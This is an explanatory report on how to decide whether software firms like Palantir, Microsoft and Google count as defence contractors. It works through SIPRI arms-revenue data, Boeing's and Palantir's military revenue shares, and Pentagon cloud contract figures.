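# When a large software firm counts as a defence contractor, and why the line is hard to draw

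## What a defence contractor is and who needs to know

A defence contractor is a firm that sells goods or services to armed forces or defence ministries. Taken literally, that covers both a company that builds fighter jets and a bakery that delivers bread to a barracks. Most people mean something narrower, but they disagree about what, and there is no single shared definition in law or statistics.

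Palantir Technologies, an American firm whose software combines an organisation's scattered data so that people can search and analyse it, is a good example of the confusion. In December 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) ranked it 93rd in its yearly list of the hundred largest arms companies (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2025*, 2026). In the S&P 500, a share index of large US companies, Palantir is listed under application software, along with Adobe and Salesforce, while Boeing is listed under aerospace and defence.

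Both lists are right by their own rules. SIPRI counts only what a firm earns from selling military goods and services to military customers. MSCI and Standard & Poor's, which developed the industry classification behind the index, classify each company by its main line of business, and Palantir earns most of its money from sales that SIPRI doesn't count. SIPRI acknowledges in *Sources and methods* that its definition is difficult to apply, but keeps it because there is no generally agreed standard to replace it.

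### The basic terms

A prime contractor has a contract directly with the government. A subcontractor supplies the prime contractor or another subcontractor. Boeing is the prime contractor for the US Air Force's KC-46A tanker aircraft, and the firms that sell Boeing pumps and wiring for the plane are subcontractors.

The US government's purchasing regulation, in *3.1001 Definitions*, defines a subcontractor very loosely, as any firm that has provided supplies or services to or for a prime contractor or another subcontractor. Read literally, that includes whoever sells Boeing its payroll software. The definition of a subcontract is narrower because the supplies or services must be for performing the government contract, so payroll software probably doesn't qualify. These definitions matter for software firms, which often sell to the military through a reseller or as part of another company's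 system. A search for contracts in the firm's own name will miss those sales.

A Pentagon rule on the security of contractors' computer systems, which FindLaw reproduces, defines a contractor more broadly. It covers any person or organisation outside the US government that has accepted "any type of agreement or order" to provide the Defense Department with research, supplies or services. Boeing, Palantir, Microsoft and Google all meet this definition, and so does the bakery. The rule uses a separate term, "defense industrial base", for the worldwide industry that can design, produce or maintain weapon systems and their parts. Boeing plainly belongs to that industry, but it is much less clear whether a firm that rents out computing power does.

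Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, such as satellite navigation or jet engines. A general-purpose product is one that a firm sells in much the same form to civilian and military customers. Jet propulsion is dual-use, but an engine built for one fighter is not a general-purpose product, since no airline could use it. SIPRI excludes general-purpose goods from its count, giving oil, electricity, office computers, uniforms and boots as examples. It does count information technology services that are specific to the military, so it may count some of a software firm's sales and not others.

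### Why software is harder to sort than hardware

Tanks are designed, built and sold for military use, and they remain military equipment after delivery, so a company that makes them is easy to identify as a defence contractor. Some hardware is less clear-cut. Boeing developed the KC-46A tanker from its 767 airliner, but the tanker has a refuelling boom by the time it leaves the plant, and converting it back into a passenger jet would be very expensive.

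Software gives fewer clues about whether its vendor is a defence contractor. A vendor can serve a bank and an army with the same code, because an extra copy costs almost nothing. Much of what the product does depends on which data the customer connects and what the customer sets it to look for, so the same program may flag suspicious payments for the bank and suspicious vehicles for the army. The vendor can also add a feature overnight after the sale, so a careful judgement about last year's version may be wrong about this year's. With cloud computing, the customer rents processing and storage in the vendor's data centres, and no product changes hands.

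Large AI models make the line harder to draw. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at the AI developer OpenAI, examined foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Hickey assessed their distinguishability, a term from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe for how easily other states can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. Hickey rated it high for hardware, medium for software, low for training data and very low for algorithms.

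The reasoning is that a developer can build a model for civilians and convert it for soldiers at little extra cost. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of data, is expensive. Fine-tuning, a later round on a smaller and more specialised data set, is cheap. A model for medical diagnosis could help with battlefield triage, and one that answers customers' questions could sift intelligence reports. Hickey concludes that whether a system is civilian or military "depends on who the user is".

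Hickey's contrasting example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles and does little else. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would have been of little use against Russian missiles. Observers could infer the system's purpose from its capabilities, which nobody can do with a general model.

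These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and they concern rival states guessing at each other's intentions from little evidence. Someone classifying a firm has more evidence, since annual reports and many contracts are public. Hickey also allows that specialisation makes the line clearer, because fine-tuning data reveals more about a model's purpose than the general data used to train the base model. If a firm has tuned a model on satellite and sensor data for military reconnaissance, the tuned version is fairly easy to classify even when the base model is not.

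The integrated circuit, a silicon chip that packs many components together, is a useful comparison because it is about as general-purpose as hardware gets. Even so, classification was easy in its first years. The online *History of Computer Communications* reproduces figures showing that the federal government bought all $4 million worth of US shipments in 1962, 72% of $79 million in 1965 and 37% of $312 million in 1968. The Apollo spacecraft's computer and the Minuteman nuclear missile's guidance computer drove the market up to 1964. Apollo alone needed 200,000 circuits from the manufacturer Fairchild, according to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*, and was the largest user through 1965.

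Those numbers include purchases by NASA, a civilian agency, so the armed forces' share was smaller than the government's. They also cover only one product, and the chip makers sold others. Still, anyone could tell from the customer list whom the integrated-circuit business served in 1962. Military business can also grow quickly while its share of sales shrinks. Government purchases grew from $4 million to $115 million over those six years, nearly thirtyfold, while the government's share fell by almost two thirds.

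AI developers earn their money mainly from consumers and ordinary businesses, and the armed forces became one customer among many later on. Nan Tian, who directs SIPRI's work on arms production, said in SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) that several trends, including AI, are "drawing more primarily civilian companies and production capacity into the defence sector". Because most of these firms' customers are civilians, it is easy to overlook the military customer or dismiss it as small.

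### Who asks, and what follows from a yes

Statisticians need to know which firms are defence contractors so they can measure the size and growth of the arms industry. If they count a firm, they add its military revenue to the industry total. Wrongly including a firm inflates the total with sales of ordinary office software, while wrongly excluding one can leave out the fastest-growing part of the industry, which in SIPRI's 2025 figures was Palantir and the autonomous weapons maker Anduril.

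Procurement officials, who buy on a government's behalf, need to know whether a firm is a defence contractor because the answer affects the terms of the purchase. They may ask a defence supplier for detailed records of its costs, but buy a commercial product on simpler terms. Wrongly treating a firm as a defence contractor can drive it away if it has no such records and little need of the military's money, while the opposite mistake can leave officials paying a price that nobody has checked against the cost of the work.

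Some investment funds promise their clients to stay out of arms, and others exist to buy arms companies. Both need to know whether a large software firm counts as a defence contractor, and each fund's own rule sets the threshold. If a fund that excludes arms wrongly classes a software firm as a defence contractor, it gives up a large holding that its clients never objected to. If it fails to recognise a firm that is one, it breaks its promise to them.

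Employees have a more personal stake in the question. An engineer may be deciding whether to take a job, stay in it or sign a petition, and working for a defence contractor can mean needing security clearance or being unable to discuss projects at home. An engineer who gets the answer wrong may give up work they would have had no qualms about, or find out later that their code helps to pick targets. Classifying the whole company doesn't help much with these decisions, because the engineer needs to know about the specific product they would be working on.

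Civilian public buyers, such as health services, city councils and tax offices, have also begun asking whether a supplier is a defence contractor. England's National Health Service signed a contract with Palantir for a data platform in 2023, and critics objected to the firm's military work. Being a defence contractor does not by itself disqualify a bidder, but it raises questions about public trust and about who could get access to the data. A buyer that wrongly classes a firm as a defence contractor may reject the best bid for a reason unconnected with the service, possibly in breach of tendering rules. If the buyer wrongly decides that a firm is not one, patients may learn of the military work from a newspaper and refuse to share their records.

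The stakes are highest for lawyers who advise on what an armed force may attack, but the label matters least to them. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a military objective as an object that, by its nature, location, purpose or use, makes an effective contribution to military action, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. This test applies to buildings and equipment, not companies, so a data centre could meet it although nobody calls its owner a defence contractor, and an arms maker's airliner factory could fail it. Wrongly classing a building as a military objective can kill civilians who work there, while wrongly ruling it out leaves an enemy's working command system alone and its operator's staff unaware of their danger.

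These people are often classifying different things. The statistician wants a figure for a whole corporate group, the engineer wants to know about a product, and the lawyer wants to know about a particular building. The thing being classified is the unit, and many disagreements about whether a firm is a defence contractor arise because people have chosen different units without saying so.

### What to look at

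Arguments about whether a particular firm is a defence contractor usually rest on its military share, its contracts or its strategic importance. Military share is military revenue divided by total revenue, for the same unit and year. It is a sensible place to start, but it is misleading when it is very low or very high.

An imaginary bootmaker earns $40 million of its $50 million annual revenue from an army, so its military share is 80%. An imaginary software group earns $2 billion of its $200 billion annual revenue from the same army for computing services, so its share is 1%. Judged by share, the bootmaker is a defence contractor and the software group is not, although SIPRI would not count the boots at all. Yet the software group sells the army fifty times as much as the bootmaker does, and more than the $1.4 billion of military revenue that Guiberteau Ricard and colleagues recorded for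 Palantir in 2025.

Contract type means the rules under which a firm sells. Governments write special terms for military work, and a firm that accepts them looks like a defence firm. But the legal labels are designed for procurement and can give very odd results when used for anything else. For instance, US law has a category of "nontraditional" defence contractor, and McCarter & English's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026) explains why even the largest foreign arms makers permanently fall into it.

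A firm's strategic importance is how badly the armed forces would cope without it. This measure includes suppliers that earn little from the military but provide a service that is hard to replace. It also includes power companies, since no base can run for long without electricity, though hardly anyone would call them arms makers.

None of the three measures shows what the firm supplies or how soldiers use it, though many people who ask care mainly about those things. ABC News' *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) reported one example from SIPRI, the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon project involving Palantir. The United States used it to identify targets in its strikes on Iran, which began in February 2026.

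Deciding whether a firm is a defence contractor requires looking at both its products and how they are used. A test based only on use would count a spreadsheet as a weapon once an officer typed a target list into it, while a test based only on the product would not distinguish an ordinary cloud service that hosts a targeting system from one that hosts a shop's website.

The rest of this report uses four firms as examples, and they differ on nearly all of these points. Boeing builds airliners and military aircraft, including the KC-46A and the T-7A trainer, and few people dispute that it is a defence contractor. Palantir sells data software to the US Army for command and intelligence work, and also to companies and civilian agencies. Microsoft sells office software, operating systems and cloud computing to almost everybody, including the Pentagon. Google sells cloud services and AI models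 to customers that include armed forces, but its parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its revenue from advertising. Neither Microsoft nor Google publishes a figure for its military revenue.

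## Measuring the military share when a firm reports it: Boeing and Palantir

The military share is military revenue divided by total revenue. Total revenue is easy to find because listed companies publish it and auditors check it. Military revenue is harder to find because no general accounting rule requires companies to report it, and those that publish a similar figure define it differently. SIPRI's yearly list is the most convenient source, but it helps to know where its numbers come from before using them to calculate the share.

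### What SIPRI counts

SIPRI counts a sale only if both the product and the buyer are military. Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, in *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2024*, apply this test to sales at home and abroad, so a rifle sold to a foreign army counts and one sold to a police force doesn't. Services follow much the same rule, except that SIPRI leaves out catering and transport in peacetime but counts supply services to forces deployed on operations. Feeding soldiers therefore counts in a war zone but not in a peacetime barracks.

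SIPRI gets its figures in three ways. Some companies state how much of their revenue they consider defence, and SIPRI uses that figure. Others report a defence division, and SIPRI takes the division's whole revenue, which may include some civilian business. When a company publishes neither, SIPRI makes an estimate from contract awards, what it knows of the company's military programmes, and figures that company officials have given to the press. The methods differ, so SIPRI warns that the figures are comparable between companies only to a limited extent. It also marks some estimates as highly uncertain, including SpaceX's but not Boeing's.

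### Boeing: which revenue to count

Scarazzato and colleagues put Boeing's arms revenue at $30.55 billion in 2024, which made it the sixth-largest arms company in the world. Arms made up 46% of its total revenue of $66.52 billion, so slightly more than half of its business was civilian.

That share is for the whole group, and it varies widely between Boeing's three divisions. Commercial Airplanes builds airliners, so its military share is close to zero. Defense, Space & Security is close to 100%, but it also makes commercial satellites and works on space exploration, according to Boeing's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that American listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Global Services is in between because it sells spare parts, maintenance and training to both airlines and armed forces. In *Segment and Revenue Information*, a note to its accounts, Boeing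 splits that division's 2025 sales to outside customers into $12.0 billion from commercial buyers and $8.5 billion, or 41%, from governments.

Even for the whole group, the military share depends on which revenue is counted as military, and for Boeing there are at least four reasonable choices.

| Revenue counted as military | 2024 | Share of $66.5 billion | 2025 | Share of $89.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
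| Defence division only | $23.9 billion | 36% | $27.2 billion | 30% |
| All sales to the US government | about $28 billion | 42% | about $31 billion | 35% |
| SIPRI's arms revenue | $30.6 billion | 46% | $34.2 billion | 38% |
| Defence division plus Global Services' government sales | $31.8 billion | 48% | $35.7 billion | 40% |

The most common shortcut is to count only Boeing's defence division, which gives too low a figure. It leaves out the work of keeping military aircraft flying after delivery, which Boeing books under Global Services. The division's civilian satellites raise the figure, but they are unlikely to make up for the missing $8.5 billion of government maintenance and parts.

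Boeing publishes the percentage of its revenue that comes from the US government, but this is an imprecise measure of its military share. The percentage includes sales to NASA, a civilian agency. It also includes foreign military sales, in which the US government buys weapons on behalf of another country, but omits whatever foreign armed forces buy from Boeing directly. There is no easy way to tell whether the NASA sales outweigh the omitted ones, so the percentage could overstate or understate the military share.

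Adding the defence division's revenue to all of Global Services' government sales probably overstates Boeing's military revenue a little, since it counts every government customer and every satellite as military. SIPRI's figure is just below this sum. In both years it is close to the defence division's revenue plus a third of Global Services' revenue. SIPRI may have calculated it that way, or the match may be a coincidence. Scarazzato and colleagues give the total without showing how they reached it.

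Adding divisions' revenues together also counts internal sales, which Boeing removes from its group total. Global Services sold $400 million of goods and services to other parts of Boeing in 2025. The effect is trivial for Boeing, but it could matter in a group whose divisions mostly supply one another.

Profit is what shareholders get from military work, but it doesn't work as a measure of Boeing's military share because a share of a loss doesn't mean much. The defence division lost $5.4 billion in 2024 and $128 million in 2025, and Commercial Airplanes lost more than $7 billion in each year.

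### Boeing: how airliners move the share

Guiberteau Ricard and colleagues put Boeing's arms revenue at $34.2 billion in 2025, up 8.9% after inflation. They attribute the rise partly to more aircraft deliveries to the United States and partly to smaller cost overruns on the KC-46A tanker and the T-7A trainer, which Boeing builds at fixed prices. Boeing (2026) reported total revenue of $89.463 billion for the same year, which makes the military share 38%, down eight points even though military revenue rose.

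Airliner sales account for the fall. Boeing delivered 600 airliners in 2025, up from 348 the year before, and its airliner revenue rose from $22.9 billion to $41.5 billion. If airliner revenue had stayed at its 2024 level and nothing else had changed, the group's total would have been $70.8 billion and the military share would have been 48%, ten points higher than the actual share for the same military work. To keep its share at 46% with the airliners it actually delivered, Boeing would have needed about $41 billion of military revenue, an increase of more than a third in one year.

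Accounting explains part of this. Boeing records the revenue from an airliner all at once, when the airline accepts the finished plane, but it records the revenue from most defence contracts gradually, as it spends money on the work. In 2024 more than 30,000 Boeing machinists went on strike for 53 days, stopping production of most of its airliners and some military products. The strike delayed airliner deliveries, which made the military share of that year's revenue higher than it would otherwise have been.

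The pandemic had the same effect on a larger scale. In 2020 airlines had little use for new planes, and Boeing's total sales fell by $19.6 billion, according to SIPRI. Its arms sales fell much less, from $34.1 billion to $32.1 billion, so by this measure Boeing became a mostly military company. SIPRI (2021) put the military share at 55% for 2020, and the same figures imply a share of about 44% for 2019.

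SIPRI's figure for Boeing's arms revenue was between $30.6 billion and $34.2 billion in 2019, 2020, 2024 and 2025, not adjusted for inflation. The share of total revenue ranged from 38% to 55%. A fund that excluded companies earning more than half their revenue from arms would have excluded Boeing in 2020 and readmitted it by 2024, though its military business had changed very little. The obvious remedy is to average the share over several years or to consider it alongside the dollar amount.

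Two mistakes are easy to make with these numbers. The first is to divide the newest military figure by an older total. Dividing Boeing's 2025 arms revenue by its 2024 total revenue gives 51%, which is wrong because the years don't match. The second is to ignore inflation when calculating growth. SIPRI reports each year's figures in that year's dollars but adjusts growth for inflation, so comparing $34.2 billion with the $30.55 billion published a year earlier gives a rise of 12%, when the real rise is 8.9%. Inflation doesn't distort shares as long as both figures are in the same year's dollars.

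### Mergers and break-ups

A company can also change its military share by buying or selling businesses. In 2020, General Electric had $4.6 billion of arms revenue out of $76.6 billion in total, a share of 6%. It then split off its healthcare and energy businesses, and what remained, GE Aerospace, had $4.9 billion of arms revenue out of $38.7 billion in 2024, a share of 13%. The share doubled even though arms revenue barely rose and probably fell after inflation.

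Rheinmetall, the German maker of tanks and ammunition, shifted much further towards arms. Arms made up 78% of its revenue in 2024. SIPRI reports that they made up all of it by 2025, because the company had sold its civilian businesses or converted them to arms production. Both changes raise the military share, but only conversion increases arms production.

The same work can also move from one kind of company to another. Ball Corporation, best known for making drinks cans, had an aerospace division, and its arms sales in 2020 were 9% of its revenue. BAE Systems, a British arms maker with a military share of 95%, bought that division in 2024 for $5.5 billion. The division's engineers went from a company that almost nobody would call a defence contractor to one that clearly is, though their work may not have changed. For a question about those engineers or their products, the division is the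 right unit to measure.

Mergers also make growth hard to measure. Raytheon Company merged with United Technologies in 2020, and the combined firm had arms sales of $36.8 billion that year. Comparing that figure with the old Raytheon's sales would have shown a large jump. SIPRI instead added up the two firms' 2019 sales as though they had already merged, a method known as pro forma, and found a fall of 5.7%. It did the same for BAE and Ball's division.

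Boeing's 2025 figures have a smaller version of the problem. Late that year it sold parts of its Digital Aviation Solutions business and bought Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier. The 2025 accounts therefore include most of a year of the parts it sold and only a few weeks of Spirit, so the military shares for 2025 and 2026 will cover slightly different businesses.

### Palantir: military customers and government customers

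Palantir doesn't have a defence division. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025 reports $4.5 billion of revenue in two segments, with 54% from government customers and 46% from commercial ones. SIPRI puts Palantir's arms revenue for the same year at $1.4 billion, or $1.37 billion in the less rounded figure in Al-Monitor's *US AI giants join top arms makers amid record sales* (2026). Using the $1.37 billion figure, the military share is about 30% of total revenue.

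Palantir's government segment brings in 54% of its revenue, while SIPRI counts 30% of revenue as military. Using the larger figure as the military share would therefore overstate it. The government segment comes to about $2.4 billion, and SIPRI counts a little over half of that. The remaining $1 billion or so comes from government customers or sales that SIPRI doesn't regard as military. The Food and Drug Administration, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health, all American civilian health agencies, are Palantir customers. The company also mentions public health administrators in Britain and a large police force in northern Europe.

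Intelligence agencies are harder to classify. Palantir began in 2003 by writing software for American spy agencies hunting terrorists. Some of those agencies belong to the Defense Department and others, such as the CIA, don't. SIPRI counts intelligence services when they relate to the operation of the armed forces, which would cover an army's battlefield analysts but leaves it unclear whether software used by the CIA counts. Palantir's accounts group all of these customers under government, so they don't resolve this. If every intelligence agency counts as military, the military share could be some way above 30%. It could hardly reach 54%, because that would require counting the health agencies as military too.

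Palantir's segment figures can also understate its military sales, because the company assigns revenue to segments by customer. If a private shipyard buys the software to build warships faster, the sale counts as commercial. SIPRI would probably leave it out too, since the shipyard isn't a military customer. Whether to include it depends on what the figure is for. A statistician who already counts the shipyard's warship sales would count the same money twice by adding the software.

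Because Palantir reports no military figure that could explain SIPRI's $1.37 billion, SIPRI must have estimated at least part of it. If the true figure were a fifth lower, it would be about $1.1 billion and the military share would be 24%. If it were a fifth higher, it would be about $1.6 billion and the share would be 37%. In either case, Palantir would not be a mostly military company, but its military business would not be negligible. The estimate is therefore reliable as an order of magnitude, but not for comparisons that depend on a few percentage points, such as Palantir's 30% against Boeing's 38%.

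### Palantir: what a first appearance means

Palantir's arms revenue grew by 67% after inflation in 2025, to $1.4 billion, and the company entered SIPRI's top hundred for the first time. Its 2024 arms revenue was therefore about $0.84 billion in 2025 dollars. The last company on the 2024 list, the British firm Ultra Electronics, had $1.07 billion, so Palantir would have needed roughly 30% more military revenue to make the list that year. Scarazzato and colleagues ranked the Indonesian arms group DEFEND ID 107th for 2023 with $0.82 billion, which gives a rough idea of where Palantir stood.

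So Palantir was already a substantial military supplier before it appeared on the list in 2025. The cutoff of a hundred companies is arbitrary. Companies can also enter or leave the list because SIPRI only ranks those for which it has enough data. EDGE, a state-owned arms group in the United Arab Emirates, dropped out after 2020 for this reason and returned in 2024 in 37th place, with 95% of its revenue coming from arms.

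Palantir's military share hardly changed over this period. Its total revenue was $2.9 billion in 2024, which implies a military share of about 28% that year, against 30% in 2025. The share was stable because the company's other sales grew almost as quickly as its military sales. In the same year, Boeing's military revenue grew modestly while its military share fell steeply. Anyone looking only at the share would have wrongly concluded that Boeing was leaving the arms business and that little was changing at Palantir.

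Order books give another measure of the government share, but a less reliable one. At the end of 2025 Palantir had $11.2 billion of contracts still to carry out, assuming that customers take up every option and cancel nothing. Governments accounted for $4.4 billion of that, or 39%, well below their 54% of revenue. Palantir leaves out another $12.3 billion of government contracts under which agencies may order up to a set maximum but haven't yet committed the money. Including those would raise the government share to 71%. The company is right to leave them out, since the orders may never come, but a journalist who adds up contract announcements will usually include them.

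Boeing's order book overstates the civilian share of its business. The defence division had $85 billion of the company's $682 billion backlog, or 12%. Airlines order planes many years ahead, and at the 2025 pace Boeing would need about ten years to deliver the 6,100 airliners on its books, while the defence division had about three years of work. Revenue is a better guide than orders for both companies because it measures what customers have bought.

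### The dispute over Palantir

Palantir is open about its military work, but people disagree over whether that work defines the company. In its annual report, it lists special forces personnel among the users of its software, alongside car workers and pharmaceutical researchers, and describes Gotham, one of its four main platforms, as a way to "see, understand, and act in the modern battlespace".

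Those who consider Palantir a defence contractor can point to its origins in counterterrorism, its fast-growing military sales and its new place on SIPRI's list. Guiberteau Ricard and colleagues describe Palantir and Anduril as new actors in the arms industry. Those who disagree can point to the 46% of Palantir's revenue that comes from businesses and to the civilian agencies that account for part of the other 54%. By SIPRI's figures, about 70% of its revenue comes from non-military sales.

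A company can earn most of its revenue outside the military and still be a defence contractor. Boeing earns 62% of its revenue that way, and few people doubt that it is one. In 2024 the military share was 18% at Airbus, 16% at Honeywell and 13% at GE Aerospace, and all three had far more arms revenue than Palantir. A low share is normal among the big aerospace companies. If the share alone decided it, Palantir would be more of a defence contractor than Airbus, which makes fighter jets and military transport planes.

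The argument has been sharpest in England. In November 2023 the National Health Service gave a group led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to build a platform that connects hospital data, such as waiting lists, operating theatre use and bed numbers. Medact, a campaigning charity of health workers, objected to Palantir's work for Israel's military. In 2025 the British Medical Association, the main doctors' union, voted against the company's role, citing its policing software in the United States and its closeness to the American government. Opponents feared that patients would stop trusting the health service with their records.

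Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, told a parliamentary committee in July 2025 that the doctors had put ideology ahead of patients. The company's more general defence, given in its annual report, is that it is "not in the business of collecting, mining, or selling data" and that its customers use the software on data they already have. It also says the software lets a customer limit who sees a record, and keeps a log of who has looked at it.

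The safeguards Palantir describes answer one objection better than the others. If the worry is that hospital records will reach an army, Palantir's military share is irrelevant, and it matters a great deal who controls the data and what the contract allows. The safeguards are relevant evidence there, although the account of them is the company's own. But access controls, however good, won't persuade someone who refuses on principle to give money to a supplier of armed forces.

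Palantir's accounts contain a similar mismatch. The company states that its operations related to Ukraine and Israel are not material to its financial results, meaning they are too small to matter to an investor. That is useful to a shareholder but doesn't address the concern of a doctor who objects to any sales to a particular army, whatever their size.

The health contract makes Palantir look slightly less military, because it adds to total revenue but not to military revenue. It is worth at most about £47 million a year (around $60 million), a little over 1% of the company's 2025 revenue. Without it, the military share would be about half a point higher. If Palantir won ten contracts like it, the share would fall by several points, with no change in what the company does for armies.

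Every customer of a mixed company helps to cover its shared costs. By that reasoning, a health service that buys from Palantir helps to support its military work, and an airline that buys a 737 helps to support Boeing's weapons business. Hardly anyone asks airlines to stop buying from Boeing on those grounds. The argument against Palantir is stronger, though, because its civilian and military customers share much more than a head office. All of its commercial customers and many of its government ones use the same platform, Foundry, and Palantir says its engineers use what they learn in one industry to develop products for others. Boeing has some overlap too, since the KC-46A was developed from an airliner, but a hospital's software is much closer to an army's than a 737 is to an F-15.

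## Estimating the military share when a firm does not report it: Microsoft and Google

Palantir at least reports its government and commercial revenue separately. Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, do not, so an outsider has to estimate their military revenue from contracts and other scattered records. The estimate will be a range, and the easiest way to get it badly wrong is to treat a contract's headline value as money the firm has earned.

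### Ceilings, obligations and revenue

Microsoft and Google both hold the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract, which the US Department of Defense set up so that military units could buy cloud computing directly from providers. The department chose them in December 2022, along with Amazon and Oracle. The government may spend up to $9 billion under the contract.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a single $9 billion ceiling on their JWCC cloud contracts, as a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed in ITPro's *Tech giants to share $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract*. CRN's *AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle Winners In Pentagon JWCC Contract* described each firm as receiving a contract with a $9 billion ceiling, but adding those up gives $36 billion, four times the actual limit. Assigning each firm a quarter of the ceiling, or $2.25 billion, is also wrong, because the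 firms compete for each order and nothing guarantees an equal split. The Pentagon committed no money at the award. It guaranteed each firm only $100,000, according to Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars*.

A firm may receive almost none of a contract's ceiling. In 2019 the Pentagon awarded an earlier cloud contract, JEDI, to Microsoft alone, with a ceiling of $10 billion. Amazon sued, a judge stopped the work in early 2020, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021.

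Spending starts when a military unit places a task order, a request for particular services under the main contract. An order's value usually covers its whole life, including later years that the unit may never take up. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages JWCC, had counted more than $3.9 billion in orders by September 2025, a date inferred from the fiscal years in Perez, *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders*.

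Obligations are the amounts the government has legally committed to pay. *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*, a page by Sweetspot, which sells contract-tracking software, puts them at $743.9 million, or 19% of the value of the orders and 8% of the ceiling. Sweetspot gives no date or source, so the gap between obligations and order value may partly reflect an older count, though the 190 orders it lists are close to the "over 200" that DISA's programme manager mentioned in 2026.

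| Firm | Obligated under JWCC | Share of total | Task orders | Average per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $390.2 million | 52% | 77 | $5.1 million |
| Microsoft | $237.0 million | 32% | 79 | $3.0 million |
| Oracle | $95.2 million | 13% | 20 | $4.8 million |
| Google | $21.6 million | 3% | 14 | $1.5 million |

Counting orders would wrongly rank Microsoft first, because Amazon has the most money in obligations. Google holds a quarter of the contracts but 3% of the obligations.

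Revenue comes last, because a cloud provider records it as the customer uses the service, which may be a year or more after the obligation. Govly's *Microsoft Delivery Order for Enhancing JWCC Cloud Capabilities* lists an order of 17 March 2026 with a ceiling of $6.04 million, an award of $1.76 million and a term of one year. Microsoft's financial year ends on 30 June, so if the customer uses the service evenly, about $0.5 million of the award becomes revenue in the year Microsoft won the order and $1.25 million in the next. The remaining $4.3 million of the ceiling may never become revenue.

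Officials also make mistakes with these figures. AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026) quotes the same programme manager putting the value of all the orders at "just over $7 million". That can't be right, since the single Microsoft order above has a ceiling of $6 million. She may have meant billion, in which case orders had used up most of the overall ceiling by 2026.

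### Where to look

An estimate can start with public award databases such as USAspending.gov, which the US government runs and anyone can search for free. The useful figure is obligations by year, and the search has to cover every legal name the firm uses. Google's JWCC contract belongs to Google Public Sector LLC, so a search for Alphabet would miss it. Defence contracts reach the database about three months late, so figures for the latest quarter are incomplete.

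Company filings mostly provide upper limits on military sales, not actual figures. Microsoft states in its annual reports that no single customer accounts for more than 10% of revenue, and US accounting rules treat the whole federal government as one customer. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in the year to June 2025, so its direct sales to the federal government, including civilian agencies, were below about $28 billion. Sales through resellers may fall outside that limit, because the reseller is the customer. Alphabet reports Google Cloud as a separate segment, with revenue of about $59 billion in 2025, or 15% of the group's $403 billion. That segment should include nearly all of Google's military sales, but it also includes sales to civilian customers such as banks and shops.

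Leaked and court documents can be more specific. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that company documents described a three-year, $133 million contract with Israel's defence ministry, which made the ministry Microsoft's second-largest military customer after the United States. The ranking is more useful for an estimate than the sum, because it implies that no other foreign armed force was paying Microsoft more than roughly $44 million a year. Court documents are less helpful because, although firms that lose a contract often sue, as Amazon did over JEDI, judges black out most of the prices before publishing their rulings.

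The last source is research that traces subcontracts. For *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2020), Jack Poulson, a former Google scientist who runs the research group Tech Inquiry, searched federal subcontract records and found that Microsoft had more than 5,000 subcontracts with the Defense Department and federal law enforcement agencies since 2016, and Google more than 250. Most of these deals did not appear under the technology firm's name in the main contract. The study is good evidence that a search of prime contracts misses a lot of business, but weak evidence of how much money that business brings in, because many subcontracts are small software licences and some are for the police.

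Roberto González, an anthropologist, took a different approach in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024) and reached a much larger figure, at least $53 billion in military and intelligence contracts for big technology firms between 2018 and 2022. This figure adds up contract ceilings, so it measures how much business the government was prepared to do with these firms. Dividing it by five to estimate annual revenue would repeat the JEDI mistake.

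### What hides the money

Sales through resellers are probably the largest source of military revenue missing from the estimate. The Pentagon has long bought Microsoft licences from other companies, and contract databases list the reseller as the recipient. The same happened with cloud computing before JWCC. Bloomberg Government's *New Pentagon Cloud Program Will Eat Into Vendors’ Revenue* reported that defence cloud money had been going largely to integrators, firms that assemble other companies' technology into a system, and that Dell had earned $1.6 billion from it. Some of that money went on to the makers of the software, but prime contract records don't show how much, so it would be wrong to add either all of the $1.6 billion or none of it to Microsoft's total.

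The move from resellers to direct buying can make a firm look like it is becoming more military when it isn't. The Department of the Navy (2026) announced JWCC orders for all four providers in June 2026. Each provider now has one order covering all of the Navy's use of its cloud, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Navy’s Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*. If the Navy had been buying some of that through resellers, Microsoft's obligations would rise and the number of orders would fall without the Navy using any more of its services.

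Subcontracts hide military revenue in a similar way. If an arms maker builds a command system that runs on Microsoft's cloud, the arms maker receives the defence money and pays Microsoft as an ordinary business customer. Microsoft may not know how much of that payment relates to the military system.

Public databases leave out classified work. In 2020 the CIA signed a cloud contract with Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle, reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years, and it doesn't publish the orders. Intelligence agencies that belong to the Pentagon can also buy through that contract. Even for JWCC, the Pentagon's own cloud contract, the Pentagon told Fierce Network that it would not reveal how many orders each firm had won, partly for operational security.

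Foreign militaries also buy from these firms, and their purchases don't appear in American databases. Each country publishes its contracts differently, and some publish none.

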